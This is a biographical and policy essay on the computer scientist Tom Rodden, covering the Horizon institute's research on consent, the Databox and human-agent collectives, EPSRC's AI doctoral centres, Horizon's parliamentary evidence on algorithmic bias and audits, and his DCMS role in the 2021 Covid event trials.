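# Tom Rodden: from the Horizon institute to UK government science adviser

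## Research at Nottingham and the founding of Horizon, to 2016

Tom Rodden is a British computer scientist, Professor of Computing at the University of Nottingham and, since 2023, its Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Knowledge Exchange. He helped found the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute (Horizon), a centre there that studied personal data and digital technology in everyday life until its funding ended in December 2025. According to the university's biography, *Professor Tom Rodden*, he was second in command at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) from April 2016 to January 2019, then Chief Scientific Adviser at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) until September 2023. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2024, and he received a CBE in the 2025 New Year Honours.

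Rodden's field is human-centred computing, the design and study of computer systems that starts from how people behave and what they need. He has worked in two of its branches throughout his career. Computer-supported cooperative work studies how people do things together through computers and how to build systems that help them do so. Ubiquitous computing puts computers into everyday objects and places, so a person may use dozens in a day without sitting down at one.

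EPSRC, the UK's public funder of engineering, physical science and computing research, paid for most of the large projects Rodden worked on. In April 2018 it became part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings the research councils together. DCMS made the government's digital policy until February 2023, when most of that work moved to a new department. A Chief Scientific Adviser (CSA) is a department's senior scientist and advises its ministers and officials on evidence.

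### From Lancaster to Equator

Rodden received his doctorate from Lancaster University in 1990 with a thesis on how software tools could support cooperation among programmers. He stayed at Lancaster until 2001, when he moved to Nottingham and became director of Equator, a six-year, EPSRC-funded research programme. An older University of Nottingham biography describes Equator as a collaboration of eight research institutes on technologies that interweave the physical and digital worlds. The University of Southampton's *Equator* describes how, for example, researchers combined a physical city with a digital version of it to help people understand the place and find their way around. Nottingham also credits the project with some of the first mobile applications for tourists and with performances that the researchers made with artists.

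This work was based at the Mixed Reality Lab, a Nottingham research group that builds and studies systems mixing physical and digital interaction. On *About Me*, an undated page on his website, Rodden says that he co-directs the lab and that it has over fifty researchers.

Much of the lab's method is called "in the wild" research. Researchers give people a working prototype to use in their own homes, streets or workplaces and watch what they do with it, often over months. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Thomas Rodden FREng* credits Rodden with developing this kind of prototyping, along with ethnographic studies, in which a researcher observes people closely in their ordinary setting. It lists air traffic control, banking, tourism and disaster response among the areas where he oversaw the use of these methods. Fellowship citations tend to be generous, and social scientists at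 Lancaster and elsewhere also did much to bring ethnography into computing. A study in a few real homes can reveal problems that no laboratory would, but it is hard to repeat and provides little evidence of how common those problems are.

The Homework project was one such study. Homework's *People* lists Rodden as its principal investigator at Nottingham, and the grants totalled about £1.65 million, according to figures in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Completed Research Grants*. The team built new interfaces to help households understand and manage their home broadband, then left them in homes for several months at a time. Two of the co-investigators, Richard Mortier and Andy Crabtree, later worked on the Databox, a device for keeping personal data at home.

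### Horizon: money, purpose and leadership

EPSRC's first grant to Horizon began on 1 October 2009, as part of a national programme on the digital economy. According to the grant record, UKRI's *Horizon*, the aim was to put ubiquitous computing to economic use in a way that society would accept. The organising idea was the "lifelong contextual footprint", the digital trail each of us leaves over a lifetime, which captures how we deal with digital services. Horizon would study what infrastructure such a trail needs, what businesses might do with it and how people would feel about that. It planned to build services with more than 30 outside organisations, at first in the creative industries and transport, and test them in real use. Project partners included the BBC, Ordnance Survey, Network Rail, the credit-data company Experian and the Alton Towers theme park. Cambridge supplied expertise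 in distributed systems, and Reading in mathematical modelling and advertising.

An early study, from 2011, was about smart electricity grids. Researchers wrote six short stories set in three homes of the near future and turned them into narrated films. Each story had a light version, in which users lived in perfect harmony with the technology, and a dark version, in which they were always in conflict with it. The researchers then used the films as prompts in workshops with consumers. The plan also included engagement with policy makers from the start, but only as one item in a long list that included doctoral training and launching new companies.

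The first grant was worth £12.6 million and ran to September 2015, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *A Celebration of 15 Years* (2025), and the university committed £16 million of its own. Horizon's *About us* puts the initial funding at £40 million, which covers both the research hub and the centre for doctoral students and includes contributions from over 100 academic and industrial partners. A second EPSRC grant, of about £4 million, funded the work until July 2020. When it was awarded, Horizon had more than 50 researchers and over 200 partners.

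The second grant also changed Horizon's emphasis. In the University of Nottingham's announcement, *University shares £23m investment in 'Digital Britain'* (2015), the computer scientist Derek McAuley spoke of growing public concern over the exploitation of personal data. Horizon would turn from analysing centralised "big data" to the private and ethical use of "human data", the data that phones and wearable devices collect about their owners.

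Sources disagree about who led Horizon, which matters when crediting its work to Rodden. The record of the first grant lists McAuley as director, with Rodden supporting him. On his own website, Rodden calls himself deputy director. The July 2015 announcement names four professors as leaders (Steve Benford, McAuley, Rodden and Sarah Sharples) and gives McAuley the title of Director. Yet when Rodden left for EPSRC in 2016, Horizon Digital Economy Research's news item *Director of Horizon appointed as Deputy CEO of EPSRC* called him Director and added that he would keep the title during the two-year secondment. On the *About us* page, which dates from after the follow-on funding, McAuley signs the welcome as Co-Director.

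Most likely, McAuley directed Horizon from the beginning with Rodden as his deputy, and the two shared the directorship by 2016. The University of Nottingham (2024) called Rodden "one of the founding members" when the Royal Society elected him, while his official biography says he founded Horizon and formerly co-directed it. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Professor Tom Rodden Receives CBE in New Year Honours* describes him as a "former founding academic and Director". "One of the founding members" fits the early documents best. Sources also differ on the founding year, which the 2015 announcement gives as 2008, perhaps because the planning began then. McAuley retired as Director in January 2024, more than seven years after Rodden had gone to EPSRC.

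### Consent and the reading of contracts

Companies that want to use someone's personal data commonly ask for consent by having the customer tick a box to accept the terms and conditions. That consent means little if the customer cannot understand the text. Luger, Moran and Rodden addressed this problem in *Consent for All* (2013), a paper for the main international conference on human-computer interaction, held that year in Paris. Ewa Luger, then a doctoral student at Horizon's training centre, is now a professor at Edinburgh and helps direct a national programme on responsible AI.

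The study took the terms and conditions of energy suppliers and scored them with SMOG, the "Simple Measure of Gobbledygook", a formula that G. Harry McLaughlin published in 1969. SMOG estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs in order to understand a text. It uses only two counts, the number of sentences (S) and the number of words with three or more syllables (P):

grade = 3.13 + 1.043 × √(30 × P / S)

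For an invented contract with 30 sentences and 144 long words, the fraction under the root is 144. Its square root is 12, which multiplied by 1.043 gives about 12.5. Adding 3.13 gives a grade of 15.6, or between three and four years of university in the American system the scale uses. If a lawyer replaced half of the long words with short ones, the grade would fall to 12.0, the end of secondary school.

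Luger, Moran and Rodden's choice of the energy sector makes the point more strongly than a study of social networks would have, because nearly every household has to buy energy, while joining a social network is optional. The paper has also been cited outside computing. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a behavioural-science group that began inside the UK government, cites it as evidence that people who do read company terms find them hard to understand.

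Reading scores are attractive for regulation because they are easy to produce and anyone can check them. Two years after the study, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gave them a possible use by requiring consumer contracts to be in "plain and intelligible language". The Act leaves open how a court or regulator should decide whether a contract meets that standard. In *Assessing plain and intelligible language in the Consumer Rights Act*, Conklin, Hyde and Parente (2019) asked whether reading scores could help.

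They could help only so far. SMOG measures only the text, so a high grade predicts that people will struggle but doesn't show that anyone has. It is also easy to game. Cutting each sentence of the invented contract in two, while keeping all 144 long words, lowers the grade from 15.6 to 12.0. Removing half the long words would have the same effect on the grade, yet the customer's obligations are as obscure as before. *Research shows most online consumer contracts are incomprehensible but still legally binding*, an article in The Conversation, also warns that firms might engineer good scores for texts that remain hard to understand.

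Simpler wording may not improve comprehension much. In a guide for businesses, the Behavioural Insights Team (2019) listed shorter terms and simpler language among the techniques with mixed evidence. Its list of ways to improve understanding includes presenting key terms as frequently asked questions, using icons and comics, and giving information in short chunks when the customer needs it. The team also cites McDonald and Cranor's 2008 estimate that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policies they encounter online. Better prose would reduce that time, but hardly enough for people to read them all. *Consent for All* is good evidence that one common form of consent is weak, but much weaker evidence that plain language would fix it.

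### The Databox

Another approach is to ask people to hand over less data. In *Personal Data*, Haddadi, Howard and colleagues (2015) described the Databox, a small networked computer that keeps personal data in the owner's home and lets outside programs work on it there. Their starting point was that most earlier services promising people control of their data stored everything in the cloud, so users had to trust the service, the firms that ran its servers and the authorities in the country where the servers were located.

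A later paper, *Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things* (2018), describes how data flows through the Databox. A company that wants to process someone's data writes an app and offers it in the Databox's app store. The app comes with a manifest, a list of the data sources it needs and what it will do with them. The owner must explicitly authorise this access when installing the app, and the box blocks anything beyond it. The app runs on the box itself, so the raw data need not travel to the company's servers. The box records every transaction in a log.

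An energy supplier might want to offer a cheaper tariff to households that use most of their power at night. At present it might collect a meter reading every half hour, and could then work out when the family sleeps and goes on holiday. With a Databox, the supplier's app would read the meter inside the house and send back only a yes or no. In Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Mid Term Review Impact Highlights*, Crabtree presents this as a strong form of data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation should process no more personal data than its purpose requires.

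Haddadi and colleagues wanted the box to store data securely and also to let owners see what it held and what others did with their data, correct or delete entries, and change their minds about sharing. Withdrawing permission is far easier when the data stay on the box, because the owner need only switch off an app's access, whereas a company that has already taken a copy has to cooperate in deleting it. The researchers also tried to give companies a reason to take part. A customer who refused to share data could pay money instead, and a firm that never held sensitive records would have less to protect and fewer countries' laws to comply with.

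Rodden did not co-write the 2015 paper, whose six authors worked at Queen Mary University of London and at Cambridge. The main link to Horizon is McAuley, whose name appears on the version the team presented at a conference in Aarhus that year. *Valorising the IoT Databox* (2016) lists Haddadi, Mortier and McAuley in its acknowledgements as the researchers supported by EPSRC's Databox grant of just under £1 million. Rodden's connection to the device is a small intellectual debt to Homework, a project whose interfaces Haddadi and colleagues suggest as a possible model for making the Databox usable.

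The manifest and the log are probably the most useful parts for a regulator, because they would let an auditor compare what a company said it would do with what its app did. The box would also make it easier to move data between competing services, since rival apps could run on the same store of data. This is relevant to the right to data portability, which European law introduced in 2018.

In their 2015 paper, Haddadi and colleagues write that no earlier system of this kind had really succeeded. They name four barriers: keeping the box always reachable, getting people to trust its software, handling their complicated preferences, and making the whole system easy to use. Even if the raw data stays at home, a company that sends the box enough harmless-looking queries may be able to infer data it was never allowed to see. Much personal data also concerns several people. A household's energy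 readings describe everyone who lives there, and it is not obvious which of them should be able to authorise an app. One co-author who tried to gather their own digital records ended up with over 55 gigabytes of data in many formats, some of it more than ten years old.

The design also brings back part of the problem that Luger and colleagues had found in contracts. At installation, owners still agree to a list that somebody else wrote, and it protects them only if they read it. This list, the manifest, should be shorter than a contract, and the box enforces it, whereas a contract cannot enforce itself.

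By 2018 the team had shown the Databox to more than 5,000 of BT's customers and decision-makers at an industry event, and had worked with the BBC on a "living room of the future" that used personal data without exporting it. These demonstrations proved that the system could run and that large companies found it interesting, but not that households would buy a Databox or that firms would give up their own copies of the data.

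### Sharing control with software

Rodden was one of seven co-authors of the third piece of research, *Human-agent collectives* (2014), which appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine. It came out of ORCHID, an EPSRC programme worth about £5.5 million that also produced the consent study. An agent here is a program that acts on its own towards a goal. In 2014 that meant planning and coordination algorithms, not the language models that do such work today. A human-agent collective is a group of people and agents in which people sometimes direct the software and sometimes take direction from it.

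*On Human-Agent Collectives* (author version), by Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, explains the idea through the aftermath of a natural disaster. Rescue workers, aid organisations and local volunteers arrive with drones, vehicles and medical supplies, and each morning they register what they have and which tasks they want. A person or a program proposes a plan. The responders accept it or ask for changes, and the software re-plans until everyone agrees. A team of drones may start by photographing an area with orders not to disturb anyone, but a drone that has to manoeuvre in a tight space to view a building can request human help. As the operation grows to hundreds of people, the coordinators may leave more of the planning to software, then take it back when they see it misjudging how tired the crews are.

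The first research problem in this scene is deciding when the person should be in charge and when the program should be, which Jennings and colleagues call flexible autonomy. They argue that people cannot sensibly share control with a program that gives results without reasons, so agents would have to show their reasoning. The second problem is forming and disbanding teams quickly. Existing algorithms could coordinate tens of participants, but a disaster might involve hundreds or thousands, many of whom would prefer to stay with colleagues they know.

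The third problem is incentives, on which the paper offers some evidence from two contests. In the Red Balloon Challenge, an American contest to find balloons scattered across the country, the winning team paid both the people who found balloons and those who had recruited them. This worked very well. Essentially the same scheme attracted very few volunteers in a later contest that appealed mostly to people's wish to save heart patients. A reward that works in one setting may therefore fail in another, so designers cannot assume that money will motivate people.

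The last problem is accountability. The system needs a record of where each piece of information came from, who or what handled it and how, so that people can later find out why a decision went wrong. If a drone's report sends a crew to the wrong street, investigators will want to know whether a person or a program chose that street, and on what data. This problem bears most directly on regulation, since no rule about liability can work without such a record. Jennings and colleagues admit that the record would be hard to keep, because much of what people do in an emergency leaves no digital trace. They also leave open who should be held responsible once the facts are known.

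The paper sets out a research agenda and describes a hypothetical disaster. It reports no results from a collective working at the scale it describes, so it cannot show that control would pass smoothly between people and machines under pressure. It does give policymakers a list of questions that a regulator would have to answer, written some years before most regulators began to ask them.

Jennings and colleagues end by discussing consent. Systems like these would gather data on people continuously, yet the usual practice is to ask people once to agree to a complicated set of terms. They call this a transactional model, note that the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill had already questioned it in medical ethics, and cite a second 2013 paper on consent by Luger and Rodden. This objection is more fundamental than the one about reading scores, because even a perfectly clear contract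 cannot tell people what a system will infer about them a year later. Jennings and colleagues want people to know how software uses their data and to have some way to withdraw, but they do not say how often a system should ask again, or what should happen to a rescue plan when someone involved in it says no.

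## AI research funding and Horizon's evidence to Parliament, 2014 to 2019

From 2016, Horizon's ideas could reach government in two ways. Rodden had moved to EPSRC, where he helped decide which research received public funding. McAuley and others at Nottingham kept sending parliamentary committees written evidence about data and algorithms. Anyone may submit such evidence, and a committee can publish it and cite it in a report, to which the government then replies. The two routes overlapped in time and subject, but Rodden's name is not on Horizon's evidence about algorithms and AI.

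### Rodden at EPSRC

Rodden took up the new post of Deputy Chief Executive at EPSRC on 18 April 2016. According to the University of Nottingham's *Professor Tom Rodden announced as EPSRC’s Deputy CEO* (2016), he would work alongside the chief executive, Philip Nelson, and continue some of his research at Nottingham. His title changed to Deputy Executive Chair when EPSRC joined UKRI in April 2018, and he stayed nine months beyond the planned two years.

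According to the biography that both the government and the University of Nottingham use, Rodden was responsible for research strategy at EPSRC and was UKRI's lead for AI and for e-infrastructure (shared computing and data facilities). The biography doesn't define the lead role, but he most likely coordinated the research councils' plans in these two areas, since each council had its own budget and its own interest in AI.

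Rodden seems to have said little in public about AI research in these years. On his appointment he spoke of a general aim, to "create an environment that delivers world class research". Nelson usually spoke for the council, including in R&D World's *Six High Performance Computing Centers to be Officially Launched at Thinktank* (2017), an article on £20 million of EPSRC money for powerful computers that academics and companies could share, and in the government's announcement *Funding for £84 million for artificial intelligence and robotics research*. Both investments fall within the areas that Rodden's biography credits to him, but that does not show he was responsible for either.

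### The AI doctoral centres

EPSRC's funding for a new generation of AI students followed a review of the British AI industry, which the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti completed for the government in October 2017. They recommended at least 200 extra PhD places in AI at leading universities, with the number rising every year.

In January 2018 EPSRC invited bids for 90 to 120 doctoral training centres, mostly in its own subjects, each of which would train PhD students together in yearly groups. It was then asked to deliver 10 to 20 more centres in AI on behalf of all of UKRI. The AI call opened in February, before UKRI had formally started work. EPSRC's *Centres for Doctoral Training Town Meeting* (2018), a set of slides for applicants, mentions the request but not who made it. The timing suggests that the request came from the government, which was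 then preparing its response to Hall and Pesenti.

A bid had to be at least half about AI but could come from any research council's field, so centres for AI in medicine or the environment were eligible alongside those in computer science. Each centre had to take at least 50 students. UKRI would fund the equivalent of at most 40 studentships, and at least a fifth of the studentship money had to come from other sources.

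Panels invited 37 AI bids to the full competition. Under EPSRC's plan, outside reviewers would judge each proposal on its own, and interview panels of four or five people would then each compare a batch of proposals in November 2018. Roving members would help keep standards even across the panels. EPSRC and UKRI kept the final decision, and could also consider how well the winning bids covered different disciplines and priorities. Rodden was in post for almost all of this process, and if he influenced which bids won, he probably did so at the final decision.

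UKRI announced the result, 16 centres at 14 universities, on 21 February 2019, after Rodden had left for DCMS. Times Higher Education reported that UKRI was providing £100 million, companies such as Google and Rolls-Royce £78 million and the universities £23 million, to support 1,000 students over five years. That is about £200,000 a student, half of it from UKRI. Roughly 200 students a year matches the minimum in the Hall-Pesenti review, but doesn't include the yearly growth the review called for.

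Some of the centres worked on questions close to Horizon's. The University of Bath's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable responsible and transparent AI* (2019) describes a centre for at least 60 PhD students, recruited from engineering, social science and policy as well as from AI. EPSRC required every bid, in AI or any other subject, to include training in responsible innovation, which teaches researchers to consider the effects of their work on society. Officials were to reject any proposal without it before review. Because this rule applied to every centre, a focus like Bath's is poor evidence of what Rodden wanted as AI lead.

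Rodden can reasonably take some credit for the centres, because a senior official responsible for both strategy and AI would normally have overseen a call like this. How much is unclear, since Hall and Pesenti had asked for the places, the government had found the money, and dozens of reviewers and panel members assessed the bids. EPSRC would almost certainly have run the competition under a different deputy, though perhaps with slightly different priorities. The scheme also continued after he left the post, with UKRI later putting another £117 million into 12 AI centres.

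### UnBias and its youth juries

Much of Horizon's evidence on algorithms came from UnBias, an EPSRC-funded project that Nottingham ran with the universities of Oxford and Edinburgh. McAuley led the project, and the co-investigators included Ansgar Koene and Elvira Perez Vallejos, both senior research fellows at Horizon. Rodden was working for EPSRC at the time, but that doesn't mean he was involved in the grant.

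The project studied search engines, recommender systems, news feeds and other services in which an algorithm chooses what each user sees. Its researchers wanted to know how companies design these services and how people experience them, especially users aged 13 to 17. They reviewed past controversies over biased algorithms and ran workshops with companies, teachers, charities and academics. They also held "youth juries", in which young people discussed how algorithms affect them and what would make them trust the online world more. The team planned to use this work to produce policy recommendations, ethical guidelines and a "fairness toolkit" that young people would help to write.

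Every algorithm that ranks or selects has to favour some things over others, so the researchers needed a way to separate acceptable bias from the rest. They called a bias "operationally justified" if the algorithm needs it to do its job. For example, a program that decides which patients a hospital should see first ought to favour frail people. If it also moved patients down the list because they lived in a district with poor medical records, that bias would serve no purpose, and the hospital might never notice it unless someone looked for it. UnBias was about unjustified bias. The distinction is useful, although it leaves open who decides what an algorithm's job is. A lender might say that its algorithm's job includes avoiding anyone whose neighbours have defaulted.

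Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute's *Algorithms in decision-making*, which the Nottingham and Oxford teams sent to the House of Commons in April 2017, includes the juries' early findings. Many of the young people did not trust the digital world. Most accepted that something has to filter and rank large amounts of information, but they were suspicious because they could not see how it worked. Many were surprised to learn that recruitment agencies used algorithms. They thought school lessons on online safety did not go far enough, and they wanted to be taught how algorithms work and to have clear online choices that made a real difference.

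The submission doesn't give the number of jurors or explain how the team chose them, so "many" can't be used to estimate a share of British teenagers. Young people who have just spent a session discussing algorithms may also be more worried about them than their classmates. The juries are better evidence of what teenagers ask for once they understand the subject, which was probably more useful to a committee than another opinion poll.

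### What Horizon told Parliament

Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute's *Policy Impact* lists 13 parliamentary inquiries to which the institute contributed between 2014 and January 2019, on subjects from digital skills to fake news. The earliest was a Commons inquiry into social media data in 2014. In October 2016 Horizon wrote to an inquiry about the interim chair of UKRI, where Rodden would soon have a senior role. In May 2018 it sent evidence to a House of Lords committee that was considering whether to regulate the internet, and the committee published *Regulating in a digital world* in March 2019. The list usually shows that a report followed Horizon's submission, but that is weak evidence that the submission changed anyone's mind.

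The Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, began its inquiry on algorithms in February 2017 and resumed it after the general election. Horizon and its Oxford colleagues argued that transparency should be "meaningful", by which they meant that ordinary people could understand and use it. They said that publishing thousands of lines of code would not achieve this, and that people should be able to find out how an algorithm had reached a decision about them and challenge it if they thought it unfair. They also warned that completely unbiased algorithms were an unrealistic goal, and that companies' commercial interests should not override people's right to information about themselves.

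They also pointed out a gap in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that came into force in May 2018. The GDPR lets people challenge an automated decision only if no human took part in it and it significantly affects them. Many algorithms only advise a human, and the rule does not cover a decision in which, for example, a bank clerk approves whatever the computer recommends.

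The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee received 78 submissions and heard from 21 witnesses in person. Its report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, published in May 2018, cited the Nottingham and Oxford evidence in three paragraphs of the chapters on bias and transparency. The MPs used it to explain that complex systems have more stages at which errors can enter and build up, and that companies now buy algorithms ready-made and train them on their own data, so nobody sees the code and the data together. The third paragraph, on trade secrets, drew on the researchers' warning about commercial interests and their question of whether patents could help, since an inventor has to disclose an invention in return for protection.

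These passages all describe problems. When MPs discussed remedies, they relied on other sources, even for points that Horizon had also made. They agreed that the GDPR left a "grey area" around advisory algorithms, but credited the concern to the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications and to University College London. They quoted Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute on terms and conditions that nobody reads, the subject of the 2013 consent study. MPs didn't necessarily ignore Horizon, because when several submissions make the same argument, a committee has to pick one or two to cite, and it often prefers witnesses it has questioned in person. One such witness was Nick Jennings, who had written *Human-agent collectives* with Rodden and others. He appeared for the Royal Academy of Engineering and told MPs that people often train algorithms badly because they don't fully understand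 them.

Koene sent separate evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on AI in September 2017. Much of *Written evidence (AIC0208)* (Koene, 2017) repeats the April submission almost word for word, often with "AI" in place of "algorithms". In the new material, on who gains from the technology, Koene named the companies with the most data, and then the consumers who most resemble the programmers, whom he described as white, male and upper-middle class. Developers, he argued, naturally test a product on themselves and improve what they notice. He gave the example of Joy Buolamwini, a Black researcher at MIT who had to put on a white mask before some face-recognition software would detect her. He answered "No comment" when asked what to do about the data monopolies of large companies.

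Koene also predicted that AI would keep growing for about five years by sorting data and matching patterns, and would then need new scientific ideas to handle more open-ended work. By the end of those five years, language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, were doing a good deal of open-ended work.

The Lords published their report in April 2018 and proposed five principles for AI. One was that systems should be intelligible and fair, and another was that all citizens have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside AI. The young people in the UnBias juries had asked for something very similar, but calls for fairness and better education were common in 2018, so the similarity does not show that the Lords took the idea from Koene.

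### An auditor for algorithms

In April 2017 Horizon and Oxford described a system of independent audits, in which experts at a neutral body, possibly linked to government, would examine algorithms and certify those that passed. They presented it as a suggestion that kept coming up among researchers and in their own workshops, so the idea was not originally theirs, and they did not formally recommend it. For a fuller argument they referred MPs to "An FDA for Algorithms", a paper in which Andrew Tutt proposed a regulator modelled on the American agency that approves medicines.

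Audits are attractive because they avoid the conflict between transparency and trade secrets. A lender might refuse to publish the program that scores its customers, or the data it uses, because rivals could copy the program and the data might reveal personal details. It could still show both to an auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement. The auditor might then invent pairs of applicants identical except for their sex or ethnic background and check whether the program scored them differently. If it didn't, the lender would get its certificate and the public would have some assurance.

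An auditor also needs an agreed test, and Koene was chairing a group writing one for algorithmic bias at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards. It would cover how to benchmark an algorithm, how to choose the data for checking it and how to tell customers what it is suitable for. A certificate would apply only to that purpose, so if the lender's program was certified for mortgages, the certificate would no longer be valid if a letting agent started using the program to screen tenants.

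One difficulty with auditing algorithms appeared in Horizon's own evidence. If code and training data are never held in the same place, an auditor may have no single place to inspect both. Another is that an algorithm that keeps learning can pass its audit and go wrong later. MPs cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches. It worked well at first but became less accurate when news coverage led healthy people to search for symptoms. Certificates for such systems would have to expire, and someone would have to pay for repeat audits.

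In a May 2018 report, MPs wrote that audits and certification should help to tackle bias, along with codes of conduct and ethics boards, and that such measures were "urgently needed". They asked the government to give the task of comparing these tools immediately to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body it had announced the previous November. They did not ask for a new auditing body. The report's section on audits cites Google, the Alan Turing Institute, Goldsmiths and several others, but not Horizon.

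The government replied on 10 September 2018. It did not agree to make auditing tools the Centre's first job, as Civil Service World reported in *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*. It expected the Centre to find and share good practice, such as codes of conduct, standards and principles. Over seventeen months, the proposal had changed from a body with the power to certify algorithms to a comparison of possible tools, and then to a general duty to share good practice.

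MPs had also wanted the Centre and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, to look at how people could challenge any significant decision by an algorithm and seek redress. The government replied that the Centre would keep existing regulation under review, but offered no new legal right to challenge such decisions. The committee's chair, Norman Lamb, then wrote to the Information Commissioner to ask what part her office would play, according to Civil Service World's *Science committee chair seeks clarity on ICO's role in algorithms oversight*.

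The delay probably made it easier for the government to avoid commitments. The Register (2018) noted that by September the government could point to plans already under way, above all the Centre itself, instead of answering the harder recommendations. The reply still had some substance. Margot James, the digital minister at DCMS, which Rodden was about to join, wrote that the report would inform the Centre's terms of reference. The government also agreed to work with UKRI to find out whether algorithms needed more publicly funded research. Rodden was then UKRI's lead for AI, so this would have been part of his job, though he had only four months left in it.

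Horizon's researchers had more success with work they did themselves. Koene co-wrote a summary of research on algorithmic bias for the Centre in 2019. The IEEE eventually published his group's standard, which is voluntary for companies, and Horizon announced it in January 2025.

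## Scientific advice at DCMS and the Covid event trials, 2019 to 2021

When Rodden joined DCMS in January 2019, he said he wanted to help keep the UK "at the leading edge of the digital revolution", according to Horizon's *Professor Tom Rodden appointed Chief Scientific Adviser to DCMS*. But his best-documented work there was on the Covid risk at football matches, theatres and music festivals.

### What the adviser does

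A departmental CSA gives advice, brings in outside experts and oversees how the department uses research. Sam Lister, who was the senior DCMS official for strategy and operations, described the job this way to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in *Witness Statement of Sam Lister* (Lister, 2023). The adviser can tell a minister what the evidence supports, but the minister decides and may give more weight to cost or public opinion.

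According to the Institute for Government, the network of CSAs across government meets every week under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who helps to recruit them and set their objectives. Rodden therefore answered partly to a scientist outside DCMS.

Lister says the DCMS post began with Rodden's arrival, but Research Professional News reported that Joe Butler had been interim chief scientific adviser since October 2017. Before that, the department relied on a council of outside scientists that met three or four times a year. Rodden was probably the first permanent adviser, and had to build up the office as well as give advice.

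In 2020, officials writing Covid guidance for the performing arts found no evidence on how far singing, or playing wind and brass instruments, spread the virus, so they heavily restricted both. Rodden led a programme that gathered the existing research and ran new studies to fill the gaps. DCMS then relaxed the guidance.

Throughout the pandemic, Rodden also attended meetings of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government during a crisis. In the Government Office for Science's *SAGE COVID-19 register of participants' interests*, he declared only his DCMS post and his chair at Nottingham. He declared the chair again for the event trials. Neither interest suggests a financial stake in live events, but a register of interests can't show what he argued in the meetings or whether it had any influence.

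### Research questions and outside experts

One of DCMS's two main ways of getting help from researchers is its Areas of Research Interest, a public list of questions on which the department wants evidence. It published the first list in 2018, before Rodden arrived. In 2022 Elizabeth Lomas, an academic from University College London, worked in his team on a new one, which came out in 2023.

CAPE's *Developing Areas of Research Interest* (2022), published by a project that places academics in government, describes Lomas's approach. She helped policy teams turn their needs into research questions, then tested the questions in workshops. Academics at Queen's University Belfast told her that the department's language did not match the terms researchers use, and suggested changes so that more kinds of study could answer the questions. They also reminded officials that digital solutions do not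 solve every problem. Lomas admitted that DCMS had not fully evaluated how many people responded to its 2018 list or what the department did with the research they sent.

The other is the College of Experts, which DCMS launched in December 2021 with 49 members from universities and industry. Officials can test ideas on them in private before consulting more widely. Under DCMS's terms, members volunteer about five days a year and withdraw from any discussion in which they have an interest. They are responsible for their advice, and the department for its decisions. Their time adds up to about 245 days a year, little more than one full-time adviser would work, for a department that then covered areas ranging from gambling to telecoms.

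Both schemes continue under the current CSA, Tom Crick, a computer scientist and professor at the University of Bristol, although most digital policy moved to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. The third list, which DCMS (2026) published in May, has eight groups of questions, mostly tied to what the department needs to deliver in the next two to five years. Researchers with relevant findings fill in a survey about their aims, their methods and whether the results would hold elsewhere. AI is now one of the themes running through the whole list. Crick (2026) wrote in *From research questions to evidence infrastructure* that the real test is whether the list leads to better research and decisions.

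The College has grown to 58 members since DCMS relaunched it in July 2025. One member, Jonathan Sapsed, said in Newcastle University's *DCMS Launches College of Experts to Strengthen Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2025) that he was advising on how AI affects organisations and jobs. DCMS's published list of members includes Ewa Luger, who trained at Horizon and wrote the 2013 consent study with Rodden. Her membership links Horizon to the department, but DCMS chose the members through an open process, and its list does not record what they have advised on.

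### Setting up the Events Research Programme

DCMS ran small trials in the summer of 2020, with distanced crowds at sports matches and a few hundred delegates at business events, until rising infections stopped the planned reopening. It then proposed the much larger Events Research Programme (ERP), which became one of four reviews in the government's plan for leaving lockdown, published on 22 February 2021.

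Ministers had to suspend the Covid rules for each event, and an event qualified only if it contributed to research, as Marteau, Parker and Edmunds explain in *Science in the time of COVID-19* (2022). Organisers who wanted a crowd in the spring of 2021 therefore had a strong reason to take part. The research requirement also left the programme open to the suspicion that the research was an excuse for holding the events.

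Rodden had two roles in the programme. *Witness Statement of Sam Lister* (Lister, 2025), given to the Inquiry, describes him working alongside the programme director, Martyn Henderson, and the department's director of corporate strategy, Nico Heslop. All three reported to Lister. Rodden was also one of ten members of the Science Board, which the behavioural scientist Theresa Marteau chaired. The board met weekly, approved the plan for each study and checked the results. It was officially independent, but Rodden also helped to manage the programme. His dual role gave the board quick access to the people running the events but made it somewhat less independent.

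The research covered four areas:

- whether testing could keep infected people out and help to control outbreaks
- how the venue and the behaviour of the crowd affected risk
- how much attending an event raised a person's chance of infection
- what events, and restrictions on them, meant for the economy and society

The trials ran in three phases, with the crowds growing as they went on.

| Phase | Dates in 2021 | Events | Proof needed for entry |
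|---|---|---|---|
| I | 17 April to 15 May | Nine, including the World Snooker Championship, a Liverpool nightclub and the FA Cup final | A negative rapid test, usually taken at a test site |
| II | From 10 June | Five, including Royal Ascot, the Download music festival and two England football matches | A negative rapid or laboratory test, two vaccine doses or a recent infection |
| III | Until 25 July | About 20, including Wimbledon, the Euro 2020 final, theatre in London and the Latitude festival | A negative rapid test (taken at home if preferred), two vaccine doses or a recent infection |

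In the first two phases, researchers also asked people to take two PCR tests, one around the time of the event and another five days later. PCR is a laboratory method that detects smaller amounts of virus than a rapid test. The PCR tests were for research and did not affect who got in, but many attendees and organisers did not realise this.

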